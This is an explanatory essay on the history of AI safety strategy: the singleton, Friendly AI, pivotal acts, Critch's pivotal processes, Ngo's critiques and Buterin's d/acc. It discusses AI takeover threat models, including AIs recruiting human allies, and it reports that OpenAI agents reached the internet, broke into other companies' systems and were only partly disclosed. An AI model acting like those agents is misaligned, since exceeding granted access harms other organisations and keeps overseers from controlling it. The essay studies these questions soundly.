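# How AI safety thinking moved from a single controlling power toward pluralism and concern about concentrated power

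## Why early AI safety writers expected a single controlling power

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. From about 2000 to 2020, many writers on the subject expected one project or one AI system to gain control of the world's future, and some hoped that a well-designed one would. Since 2022, much of the field has argued for keeping power dispersed, and many researchers now consider the risk of a few people seizing power comparable to that of losing control to AI. The older expectation rested on a fairly explicit argument and had critics from the start.

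The early writers were a small circle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Much of the debate took place on blogs and in their comment sections, above all on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009, and later on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time.

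*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Yudkowsky's older term, "Friendly AI", meant an AI whose goals stay benevolent. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI capability that happens when AI systems good enough at AI research design better systems, which then design even better ones. Anyone who expects this to happen fast has a reason to think that whoever starts first will end up far ahead.

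### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, named the end state a singleton, meaning a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers would include preventing any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Because the agency must be at the highest level, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

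Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers many kinds of arrangement. A democratic world republic could qualify, as could a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart, or a moral code with no ruler behind it. Suppose a code tells its followers to treat each other better than outsiders. Once enough agents follow it and can check on one another, the holdouts gain by joining, and the code may become universal. Bostrom counts such a code as a singleton if it also directs behaviour closely enough to produce coordinated action by the whole of society. He adds that a singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, and that a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions and otherwise leaving people alone.

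All of these could solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom named four that a world of many top-level powers might never solve:

- arms races, including races in weapons not yet invented;
- a race to colonise space that burns up resources everyone could have shared, an outcome Hanson had modelled in 1998;
- extreme inequality, as when a state, an elite group or one person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else;
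- evolutionary competition that rewards traits nobody values, until beings with those traits are all that is left.

In discussing inequality, Bostrom had already recognized the danger that a small group could seize power through superintelligence. He treated this as a reason to want a singleton, because he thought one set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

He acknowledged that a singleton could be dangerous. When a single state goes bad, its neighbours can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as a better example. None of these checks would work against a bad singleton, which might last forever if its surveillance and mind control were good enough. Trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still had real power could itself be disastrous.

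Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. That trend is weak evidence for a forecast, since most of the world's empires also broke up into smaller states in the twentieth century. He also argued that a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology might give one agency a lead it could use to stop others from catching up. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed this into a theory.

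### The argument in four premises

The book's central term is *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The case that the first superintelligent AI would bring such an advantage, and with it a singleton, depends on four assumptions.

1. One project reaches powerful AI clearly ahead of the rest.
2. Self-improvement carries it forward faster than rivals can follow.
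3. It can convert superior capability into control of the world.
4. Whoever or whatever directs it chooses to do so.

Even among people who took superintelligence seriously, few expected a single project to dictate the future. KatjaGrace (2014) noted this in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for a LessWrong reading group on the book, and added that the reason was often doubt that one project could overtake the entire world in under a month.

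Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had argued against the idea of a runaway leader six years earlier, in a long exchange with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. MIRI later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this could work.

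The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools for building better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had seen where computing was going years before almost anyone else, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that a large community of builders and users accumulates over time.

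From this, Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and shrink when firms buy inputs from each other, share standards and leak information. He thought leakage was the main reason farming and industry had produced less dominant winners than the origin of life, which seems to have left no trace of any rival form.

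Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. He cared most about how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. In his view, this was why human brains took over the world and Engelbart, whose computer mouse left his own brain as it was, did not. An AI that redesigns itself would change the thing doing the designing. He also objected to treating dominance as harm. A mind more powerful than all others could still be Friendly, he wrote, if it did not kill people or tell them what to do.

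Hanson's view of the size of leads has held up better so far. Several companies train models of similar strength within months of each other, and ideas spread quickly between them. This does not refute Yudkowsky's point about self-improvement, because a lead of a few months could be trivial or overwhelming depending on how fast self-improvement runs.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose capability doubles every T months, and the second project follows the same path L months behind the leader. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). With a six-month lead, the gap is 64-fold if capability doubles every month. If it doubles every six months, the gap is twofold, which looks more like ordinary commercial competition.

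If two projects' capabilities double at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays constant. The leader's relative advantage grows only if progress feeds on itself strongly enough to keep shortening the doubling time. With diminishing returns, the ratio shrinks. For example, if the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of capability, capability grows roughly as the square of time. A project with a six-month head start is then four times as capable as its rival at the end of its first year, but only about 1.23 times as capable after five years.

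The forecast depends on two quantities that nobody could measure in 2008 or 2014. Early arguments for a takeover often assumed improvement cycles of hours or less, based on the idea of a mind running at the speed of a computer chip. As of early 2026, training a successor to a large model commonly took three to six months, which allows one or two generations within a six-month lead, and building chip factories and power supplies takes longer still. Computing power also has known diminishing returns, since each further step of improvement in model performance needs a multiple of the previous computing budget. This evidence is indirect because it comes from companies improving AI. An AI that learned new skills while running, or rewrote the software around its trained core, could go through many cycles without waiting for a new training run.

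### From capability to control

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at Berkeley, estimated in a contribution to the reading group that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A commenter called diegocaleiro thought this "too strong", arguing that a project need not own half the economy if it can dominate a well-chosen part, such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere. The commenter added that a project could also steal wealth faster than the world creates it.

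Christiano replied that his figure was, if anything, modest. Ten thousand times a billion dollars is ten trillion, perhaps an eighth of world output at the time, and a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. To get ahead by theft, the project would have to be better at stealing than everyone else. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, so governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to plunder the world. He did allow one route to sudden dominance. If AI research abruptly became the most valuable activity on Earth, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it came as a surprise. Without such rapid change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional,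 so most of the disagreement stems from differing expectations about speed.

Rivals can also join forces. A leader that could beat any one competitor may still lose to several together, and competitors who expect the leader to get too far ahead to catch have good reason to combine early.

The group's favourite historical parallel was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men. Other members pointed out that the Spanish owed much of their success to smallpox and had large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a comment some years later that an AI would recruit allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. The parallel is decent evidence that a small force can exploit a divided opponent, but much weaker evidence that it can win on technology alone.

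Even a leader able to take control might not try to. One member suggested that the United States could have dominated the world after 1945 by using its few atomic bombs on Soviet cities. Another doubted it, given how much the Soviet Union had survived in 1941 and 1942. A third recalled Bostrom's point that a government would probably decline an even chance of hegemony or destruction, while an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it. KatjaGrace suggested that successful projects might sell their products instead. She remarked that the lone inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it to seize power alone. Once a company has sold versions of its AI, the copies may be stronger than all of humanity combined and still serve thousands of different customers.

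### A constitution for many AIs

At least one researcher had wanted that kind of plurality from early on. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who studied self-improving systems, gave a talk at Stanford in October 2007, and a member of KatjaGrace's reading group transcribed part of the discussion that followed. When someone asked about malicious changes to an AI's goals, Omohundro said the arrangement that made most sense to him was a large ecology of AIs and humans living under a constitution. Humans would think too slowly to police such machines, but "AIs could monitor AIs". Each member would want to obey the law and have an interest in stopping anyone who broke it. He said the thinking was only beginning and needed economists, psychologists and sociologists.

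This was a sketch, and Omohundro did not explain what would stop the AIs from rewriting the constitution together. His society of many powers might also count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense, since one of Bostrom's examples is a universal code that its own followers enforce. People who favoured a singleton and people who favoured many AIs could therefore have disagreed less than they seemed to, provided the singleton meant shared rules rather than a single ruler.

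### The plan to build a Friendly AI

Expecting a singleton did not mean wanting one, and early writers held different views on both. Bostrom thought a singleton would probably emerge and said it could be good, bad or neutral. Hanson thought a sudden takeover was unlikely, and advised anyone who feared one to promote measures that keep any one competitor from getting far ahead. Yudkowsky thought a sudden takeover was likely and concluded that, if the first self-improving AI will settle the future, people can only choose who builds it and what goals it has.

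The Singularity Institute's founding mission was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. The AI was to take its goals from what Yudkowsky called *coherent extrapolated volition*, rather than from values its programmers wrote down. It would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer, and would act where those wishes agreed. In principle, this answers the worry that a few programmers would rule the world, since they give up the power to choose its direction. But they would still decide how the extrapolation worked and when to switch the machine on.

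The technical belief that safety had to be designed into an AI from the ground up also supported this expectation. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records a meeting between MIRI and three sceptical outsiders, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, the latter now head of the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky told them that civilisation was not handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". He had little hope that MIRI could go to another project that was about to destroy the world and give it results that would make its AI safe. The work did not necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement", he said, but it would have to be done by a project far more concerned with safety than any that then existed.

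Steinhardt disagreed that safety had to be built in from the ground up. He thought that the more technical safety research was done, the later a builder could add safety. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained components, such as a vision system, that nobody fully understood. This disagreement mattered because, if outsiders can make someone else's system safe, a safety organisation can publish its findings and leave the building to others. Otherwise, careful people have to build the system themselves before anyone else does.

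### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-time LessWrong contributor, was the plan's most persistent critic within the community. *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (Wei Dai, 2013) starts from Carl Shulman's defence of small teams. Shulman expected such a team to adopt very high standards of proof and to be able to abandon a design it could not show to be safe. Wei Dai asked how the team could meet those standards. A Friendly AI design contains many philosophical assumptions, and some of them would become permanent features of the new world. Philosophers have fully solved almost none of their significant problems, so a team that believed it had the final answers would probably be wrong.

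Yudkowsky replied that hard philosophical problems have short answers once the confusion clears, and that philosophers who cannot agree about free will work so differently from him that their failures are weak evidence about his prospects. Wei Dai answered that he was not worried about wasted effort. He wrote, "What I'm afraid of is that you'll solve them incorrectly" while believing the solutions correct, and cited Yudkowsky's claim to have solved metaethics, the question of what moral judgements are. Wei Dai had the better argument here, because a mistaken team would also be confident in its method.

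Christiano rejected the two men's shared assumption that metaethics had to be settled first. He thought an AI could pursue the outcomes people would have chosen after longer thought, while leaving its owners in control to make further choices. Wei Dai's next argument shows that even some opponents of MIRI's plan expected a singleton. If AI advanced slowly, he said, people with short horizons or simple goals would deploy each new capability at once, while careful people stopped to make it safe and fell behind. He argued that the resulting drift in the world's values "can only be prevented by building a singleton". Christiano granted that a singleton could help by blocking adoption, as it could with any dangerous technology, but he thought this fell far short of showing that a singleton was the only way to prevent the drift.

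Later criticism explicitly objected to the power the plan would give its builders. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) argued that the plan was bad even given what people knew around 2013, and would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. He repeated the point about novel philosophy and added that a small team could not find every hidden safety problem in time. The plan was therefore pointless if the team was cautious enough never to launch, and reckless otherwise. He also argued that it would at some stage have given a small group "world-altering (or world-destroying) power". Most of the world would not have trusted MIRI with that power, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical constraints. The project also predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

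One commenter defended the plan, partly as devil's advocate. As he understood it, the pitch was that this was a very bad plan and "every other possible plan is even worse". He argued that a large international project would also improvise its ethics, miss hidden problems and leave key staff in a position to grab power, so listing the plan's defects proved nothing without a better alternative. Wei Dai's alternative was to delay AI while raising human intelligence, for instance through embryo selection. The commenter expected extra geniuses to speed up dangerous AI as much as safe AI. He also thought that if anything had drawn in competitors, it was Yudkowsky's public warnings about AI, not MIRI's attempt to build one.

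Another commenter said he would want the plan carried out if there were a real solution, exhaustive checking, and a sane and moral governance process. Wei Dai asked whether anyone had ever written down such a process, and doubted that one could exist alongside speed and secrecy. He compared the checking to cryptography, where algorithms with published security proofs have failed years later because an assumption in the proof was wrong, even though they had received far more scrutiny than a closed team could arrange.

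Some readers disputed the history. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade and remembered their strategy as making technical progress, building a research field and improving the judgement of people in power. He objected to the description of MIRI's plan as taking over the world, and Wei Dai changed the wording to "world-altering". The early record supports Wei Dai for the 2000s and early 2010s. In a video that went online in 2011, Yudkowsky explained the institute's purpose by saying that someone had to build a Friendly AI, and "'Someone' is us". By early 2013 MIRI had softened its official mission to building such a system only if necessary. Around 2015 or 2016 its leading researchers stopped aiming for an AI that would govern the future and aimed instead for a limited one that could carry out a single "pivotal act", stopping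 anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Wei Dai thought most of his objections applied to that plan as well.

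## The pivotal act and the case against acting alone

MIRI's researchers narrowed their aim for a technical reason. An AI that governs the future needs goals that are right in every respect, since nobody will be in a position to correct it. An AI with one task has to get only that task right, and its builders can leave out abilities the task does not call for, such as detailed modelling of human minds. The institute called this more modest design a Task AGI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the thinking a person can.)

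The design is useful only if some task is narrow enough to be safe and big enough to matter. *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained alignment theory, treats finding such a task as the central question for any limited AI. Safety alone is easy to achieve, and the entry gives a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it as an example of a perfectly safe "AI".

### A guarded term

The entry defines a pivotal act as an action that makes "a large positive difference a billion years later". It compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, with red ones good and black ones fatal. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10 to 90 per cent red is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is very welcome but not pivotal, because it leaves the game much as it was.

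One of the entry's examples is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies would have more than a year to think for every hour that passed outside. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be racing the rest of the world. Making human beings much more intelligent would also qualify, but curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not.

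Arbital calls the term "guarded" because people have a motive to stretch it. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for AI safety. A researcher who knows how to write a paper on self-driving lorries and unemployment can argue that it qualifies because unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race for AI. Each link is possible, but the paper would be one small influence among thousands. Under a loose definition, the grants would fund work that universities would have done anyway.

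The guard on the term's meaning did not work very well. According to the LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term spread quickly after MIRI released a set of written conversations in 2021, and most people picked up its meaning from context. They mostly understood it in the narrower sense, in which the first group with a powerful AI stops everyone else from building a deadly one. This report uses that sense from here on.

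A pivotal act in this sense differs from Bostrom's singleton mainly in how long it lasts. A singleton goes on governing, while a group that carries out a pivotal act needs enough power to stop rival AIs once and could then give that power up. Arbital lists preventing all hostile superintelligences as a candidate pivotal act and adds that, in the good case, the prevention is temporary. It rates a unified world government that monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case. The two ideas are closer in practice, because the ability to stop every rival on Earth amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, and a group that has one can decide to keep it. People can also rebuild chip factories, so a group that wanted lasting safety would have to act again or keep watching for rivals.

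### Why Yudkowsky thought the act had to be drastic

Yudkowsky made the case in the 2021 conversations, mainly against Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and again in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He argued that because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, several other groups will be able to destroy the world within about two years of the first. Sooner or later one of them will do it, probably by accident, so a careful leader can't protect anyone just by not building anything dangerous.

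Yudkowsky thought the leading group could not get by with a mild act. He said nobody had named a "pivotal weak act", one that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous and that would stop every other AI from destroying the world a year later. He mocked the idea of setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments. That might improve public debate, he argued, but Facebook's AI laboratory would still destroy the world six months later, or some open-source group would a year after that. If people could solve the problem with their existing abilities, they could do it now. In his view, they need an AI that can do things they cannot work out for themselves, and such an AI is not safe by default. He concluded that the first group must take a powerful and dangerous step, using an AI it has aligned correctly on the first serious attempt.

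His usual illustration became notorious. A wiki entry also called *Pivotal act* quotes it from the dialogue with Ngo: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." GPUs are the chips that train and run AI systems. Yudkowsky used the example as a slight overestimate of how much power an adequate act would take. He did not propose doing it, and thought that machines that had to find chips across the open world would be needlessly hard to align. He believed that every act that would work lay far outside acceptable opinion, and he wanted an example he could honestly say he was not recommending.

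Many listeners missed the distinction. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI, kept meeting people at community events who said that some laboratory should melt the chip factories as soon as it had AGI. When he asked whether they were serious, some backed off, but at least a dozen did not.

### Critch's objections

Critch published two posts against the idea in 2022. He objected to any institution that intends to use AGI, or help an ally use it, to shut down all other AGI projects by force. By force he meant hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flooding the media with campaigns against them, or threatening to do any of these.

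He began with how such an intention affects the institution that holds it. The institution has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and they will find it hard to work in good faith with outsiders. As the team grows, its members know each other less well, and a newcomer with ordinary opinions starts to look like a possible defector. If the team acquires a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can react. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) added that the employer may not be able to trust its own staff. People who are willing to violate others' boundaries for the greater good may have their own idea of the greater good, and one of them could walk out with the AI on a thumb drive.

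Critch predicted that planning a pivotal act would also alarm outsiders. People change jobs and talk, so other laboratories would learn of the plan. They would fear for their property and perhaps for their lives, since an attack on hardware could go wrong. Frightened competitors would race harder and take more risks, and some might plan a pivotal act of their own. Critch had no case to point to, but the founding of OpenAI gives him some support. In his original email to Elon Musk about the project, Sam Altman wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had not threatened to sabotage anyone, and a rival known to be planning sabotage would presumably cause more alarm.

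Critch accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe one, one of them will probably cause it. But he denied that the first project must therefore attack the rest. He argued that long before AGI, a company will have other surprising capabilities that it can show to influential people with no stake in the matter, and that some who had thought the danger imaginary will then help regulate it.

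He objected to AI companies planning and building ways to destroy hardware, but not to force as such. He thought humanity should develop such methods for emergencies, for instance when an AI has escaped onto the internet, and that devices which disable electronics would be far better than bombs.

Events in 2026 bear on Critch's hope that early evidence will bring outsiders in. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, report that Anthropic found its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state, and in April announced Project Glasswing to try to head off a cybersecurity crisis. That is roughly the sequence Critch had in mind. They also report that OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in May and were breaking into other companies' systems by July, and that OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July. Companies control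 much of the evidence meant to persuade outsiders, and they can be slow to share it when it embarrasses them.

### The pivotal process

Critch's alternative was a *pivotal process*, in which many people and institutions bring about a large change of course through many steps. His example was an "AI immune system", a much more secure global internet with a network of devices that send out electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Building this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. Critch thought the process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier because nobody would alarm others by trying to change the world alone. He did not predict that humanity would manage it.

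Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the world dictatorship operating the pulse emitters and how it would monitor every computer. He also asked what would happen to countries that refused, and whether drones would kill the leaders who resisted. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that vague proposals sound gentler only because they are vague.

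Other readers tried to fill in the details, which made the system look less gentle. A commenter with a background in computer security believed that a non-nuclear pulse weapon still relies on a chemical warhead, so the network would in effect fire missiles at suspect computers. A false alarm would mean a missile launched in error, possibly into China or Russia. The same commenter thought engineers could make some systems practically unhackable by using code that nobody can alter and having several separate computers vote on each result. Another doubted that this could work for a detector of rogue AI, because it has to take in data from unsafe machines and accept frequent updates as the threat changes, and both give an attacker a way in.

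These replies weaken the example more than they weaken Critch's main point, which was about who acts. Twenty governments that agree on when to destroy hardware, and can overrule each other, are more accountable than one company with a secret plan, even if the same hardware is destroyed. But dividing the work among many parties clearly does not remove the eventual need for surveillance and coercion.

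A reader on the EA Forum made a different complaint, that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, in which they worry about extinction and most organisations do not. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they cannot make the United Nations care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the reader wrote. The reader thought the task falls to whoever is there and understands the danger, because society has not assigned it to anybody. The reader agreed with Critch about the harm done by advocating aggressive action, and granted that he had discussed persuading outsiders. But the reader thought supporters of pivotal acts were more pessimistic than Critch about whether evidence would move governments, and were not committing a fallacy.

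That is probably where most of the disagreement lies. Another commenter noted that many supporters give a pivotal act a low chance of success but expect regulation to do worse. A third suggested thinking of technical and political skill as a trade-off, where more of one makes up for less of the other. At the extremes, someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political skill, and someone who already ruled the world would need no technical skill, but any realistic plan needs some of each. Critch preferred this to the either-or choice he had been arguing about.

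Defenders of the concept also did not want the subject to become taboo. Critch hoped to discourage half-joking talk of sabotage, since people who take it literally may panic. But if nobody can discuss drastic measures openly, the people who favour them will plan with less criticism, and critics will find it harder to compare those measures with the alternatives. Critch himself had to describe the measures in detail to argue against them.

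A LessWrong commenter argued that the concept misleads even as a way of thinking, because it replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is actually harder. Stories about nanobots are easy to invent, but the commenter challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. If large changes of direction usually result from many smaller ones, a single decisive act may be very rare.

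### MIRI turns to governments

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, a MIRI introduction to the subject, argue that "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made their case to the public in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and colleagues recall that it drew praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and that a congressman held it up in the chambers of Congress.

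This was a large change for an organisation that had once meant to build a Friendly AI itself. The people who had been most pessimistic about persuading governments were now trying to do so. Their plan had come to resemble Critch's pivotal process, since it involved many states acting publicly over years.

A halt still depends on central control, because it fails if one country or company secretly carries on. Somebody must track the chips, inspect the data centres and deal with those who refuse. Yudkowsky accepted this openly, writing in *Time* in March 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The questions he had put to Critch about monitoring and violence apply equally to his own treaty.

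Both the holder of the power and its scope changed. States already possess armed force and have some experience of inspecting dangerous technology, such as nuclear material. Citizens and other states have at least some means of restraining a state, but they would have none against a laboratory with a superintelligence. A treaty on advanced AI would leave taxes, borders and most other matters alone, so it would not create a singleton as Bostrom defined it unless its enforcers began to use their powers for other ends. Central control over one technology is a more modest demand than control over the future, but it would still have to last for as long as building a dangerous AI remained possible.

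### Ngo's criticism of the whole community

Critch had warned about institutions that plan to act alone, and Ngo extended the worry to the AI safety community in general. In a July 2024 essay he called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that increase its own power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, favours people who share its concerns when hiring and making grants, and tries to stop some research and models from being released. Outsiders cannot inspect its members' motives, but they see it gathering power and resist. A strategy that looks effective from inside may therefore provoke a backlash that undoes it. Ngo urged the community to care more about whether others regard its actions as legitimate.

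One objection is that any successful campaign does most of these things. Ngo granted that nobody gets much done without seeking some power, and claimed only that AI safety seeks more of it than comparable movements do. This is hard to check because environmental groups and trade unions also raise money, recruit students and place allies in government.

In a later talk, Ngo placed the problem in a history of three waves. In the first, people at the Future of Humanity Institute, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong worked out ideas and worldviews. The second was mobilisation, when people began trying to have a large effect on the world. During this wave, *Superintelligence* appeared, the funder Open Philanthropy became a separate organisation, OpenAI launched and DeepMind formed a safety team. Ngo argued that the third wave requires social and political thinking, which people had not learned from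 the habits of the first two.

Ngo's retrospective series of 2026 was much harsher. The AI safety community had planned to advance alignment faster than general AI capabilities. Ngo argued in *What just happened?* (2026) that its members had instead helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic advance those capabilities, often in the name of safety. Safety-minded researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Others worked on WebGPT partly for safety reasons, since a model that could look things up online might be more honest. Both projects contributed to ChatGPT, which a researcher from that time described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", and ChatGPT brought many billions of dollars into the field.

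Ngo especially criticized a common argument about "overhangs", which are stocks of easy progress that nobody has yet used. According to the argument, if an overhang builds up, someone may later use it all at once, so it is safer to make the progress now. He observed that safety researchers had applied this argument to one input after another, including algorithms, investment and public awareness. Each time they assumed that some other input would stay scarce and limit progress, until there were hardly any inputs left that could do so.

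Ngo said he was not confident that faster progress had been bad for the world. He was confident that people who regularly produce the opposite of their stated goals "can't be trusted with great power", and that the same goes for communities that fail to hold them to account. He included himself in this criticism. When he reread an old post that criticised the community's silence about AI companies, he found that he had voted strongly against it, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. If he is right, the pivotal act has a problem well before anyone has a powerful AI. The plan needs a group that can gain great power and then use it as intended, and the groups that have gained influence have a poor record of doing so.

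Christiano, who had worked on human feedback at OpenAI, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues. Ngo answered that OpenAI's own raters preferred a model trained on feedback to one more than a hundred times larger that had learned from examples alone. This result shows that training on feedback made models more pleasant to use, but it cannot show how much later a similar product would have arrived without it.

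Commenters disputed the larger conclusion. One thought the outcome needed no special explanation, because advancing capabilities was easier than advancing alignment, and drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race for it. If no better route existed, it is unclear that anyone made a mistake. Another argued that building language models had given people who care about minds a rare chance to influence the world. Ngo recoiled from that idea. Wei Dai instead challenged Ngo's praise for the clarity of the early community, reminding him that its leading institute, MIRI, had planned to build a Friendly AI with a small team and perhaps one philosopher. Ngo replied that this plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand intelligence and MIRI never got as far as building anything.

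The sharpest practical disagreement is over what to do next. Ngo thinks that trying to make the United States government take AGI much more seriously is likely to repeat past errors. He has also faulted AI 2040, a scenario for managing AI through strong governance, for treating a race with China as the default. But MIRI's treaty cannot happen without the United States government. In a reply on LessWrong, one reader defended the effort to alert the government as one of the few ways to deal with a company like Musk's xAI. The reader also considered persuading investors and chip suppliers to withhold support, and hiring away the company's staff, and expected that preventing catastrophe would take far more political power than the alignment community has.

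## Spreading power as a safety measure, and the problem of proliferation

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed seeking safety through technology that makes people harder to attack, rather than depending on one powerful group. The technology industry was then split between people who wanted to speed AI up and people who wanted to slow it down. According to the news site Unchained, he complained that both sides had too many plans that would give a small group "extreme and opaque power".

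Buterin's essay won approval from people in both camps. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him in 2024, noted that the investor Marc Andreessen and a social media account that warns of AI killing everyone had both shared it. Buterin thought this was because he took seriously both the fear that AI would kill everyone and the fear that it would produce a totalitarian world government.

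### Making defence easier

Buterin called his programme d/acc. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" stands for *defensive*, *decentralised*, *democratic* and *differential*. Differential acceleration means speeding up some technologies ahead of others, in this case those that help people protect themselves and that don't hand more power to a central authority. In a follow-up essay, Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, covered four kinds of defence:

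- physical, such as solar panels and batteries that make a community less dependent on distant power stations;
- biological, such as filters that clean viruses out of indoor air;
- cyber, such as formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what it should;
- informational, such as Community Notes, which lets users of a social network attach corrections to misleading posts.

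He illustrated the idea with an imaginary epidemic in 2042. Air filters have already slowed the virus, and people carry pocket testers that can detect it in a room. About 60 per cent of them wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. That is enough to bring the average number of people each patient infects below one, so the outbreak dies out without anyone ordering a lockdown.

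Buterin argued that easy defence protects freedom as well as lives. Where defence is hard, he expected a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. Frightened people may also accept a protector who never gives the power back. Small communities that can easily defend themselves have less need of a protector. Buterin's model for such communities was democratic Switzerland rather than the lords and castles of feudal Europe.

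This works only if the defences arrive in time. A LessWrong reader pointed out that people had years to notice and fix the problems Buterin cites as past successes, such as smog and the ozone hole, while a superintelligence might allow only one attempt. Another reader suspected that AI favours attackers in at least one field, persuasion. Manipulating someone is a straightforward optimisation problem, but an AI guarding against manipulation has to distinguish it from honest argument.

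### What Buterin conceded

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community. The criticism was that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, nobody has time to rebuild the world's defences, so somebody has to slow the dangerous technology down. His 2023 essay offered no specific way to do that, but in 2025 he proposed two.

Buterin's milder proposal was legal liability. He preferred to place it on the users of an AI, because they decide what it does and because this would encourage companies to build tools that stay under a person's control. Since some users could never pay for a catastrophe, he accepted that the companies that develop or run the models might have to share the liability. He also suggested making people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and does great harm with it, which would give everyone with a computer network or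 a laboratory a reason to secure it. He admitted that liability would do little about armed forces, which he considered the most likely source of a disaster.

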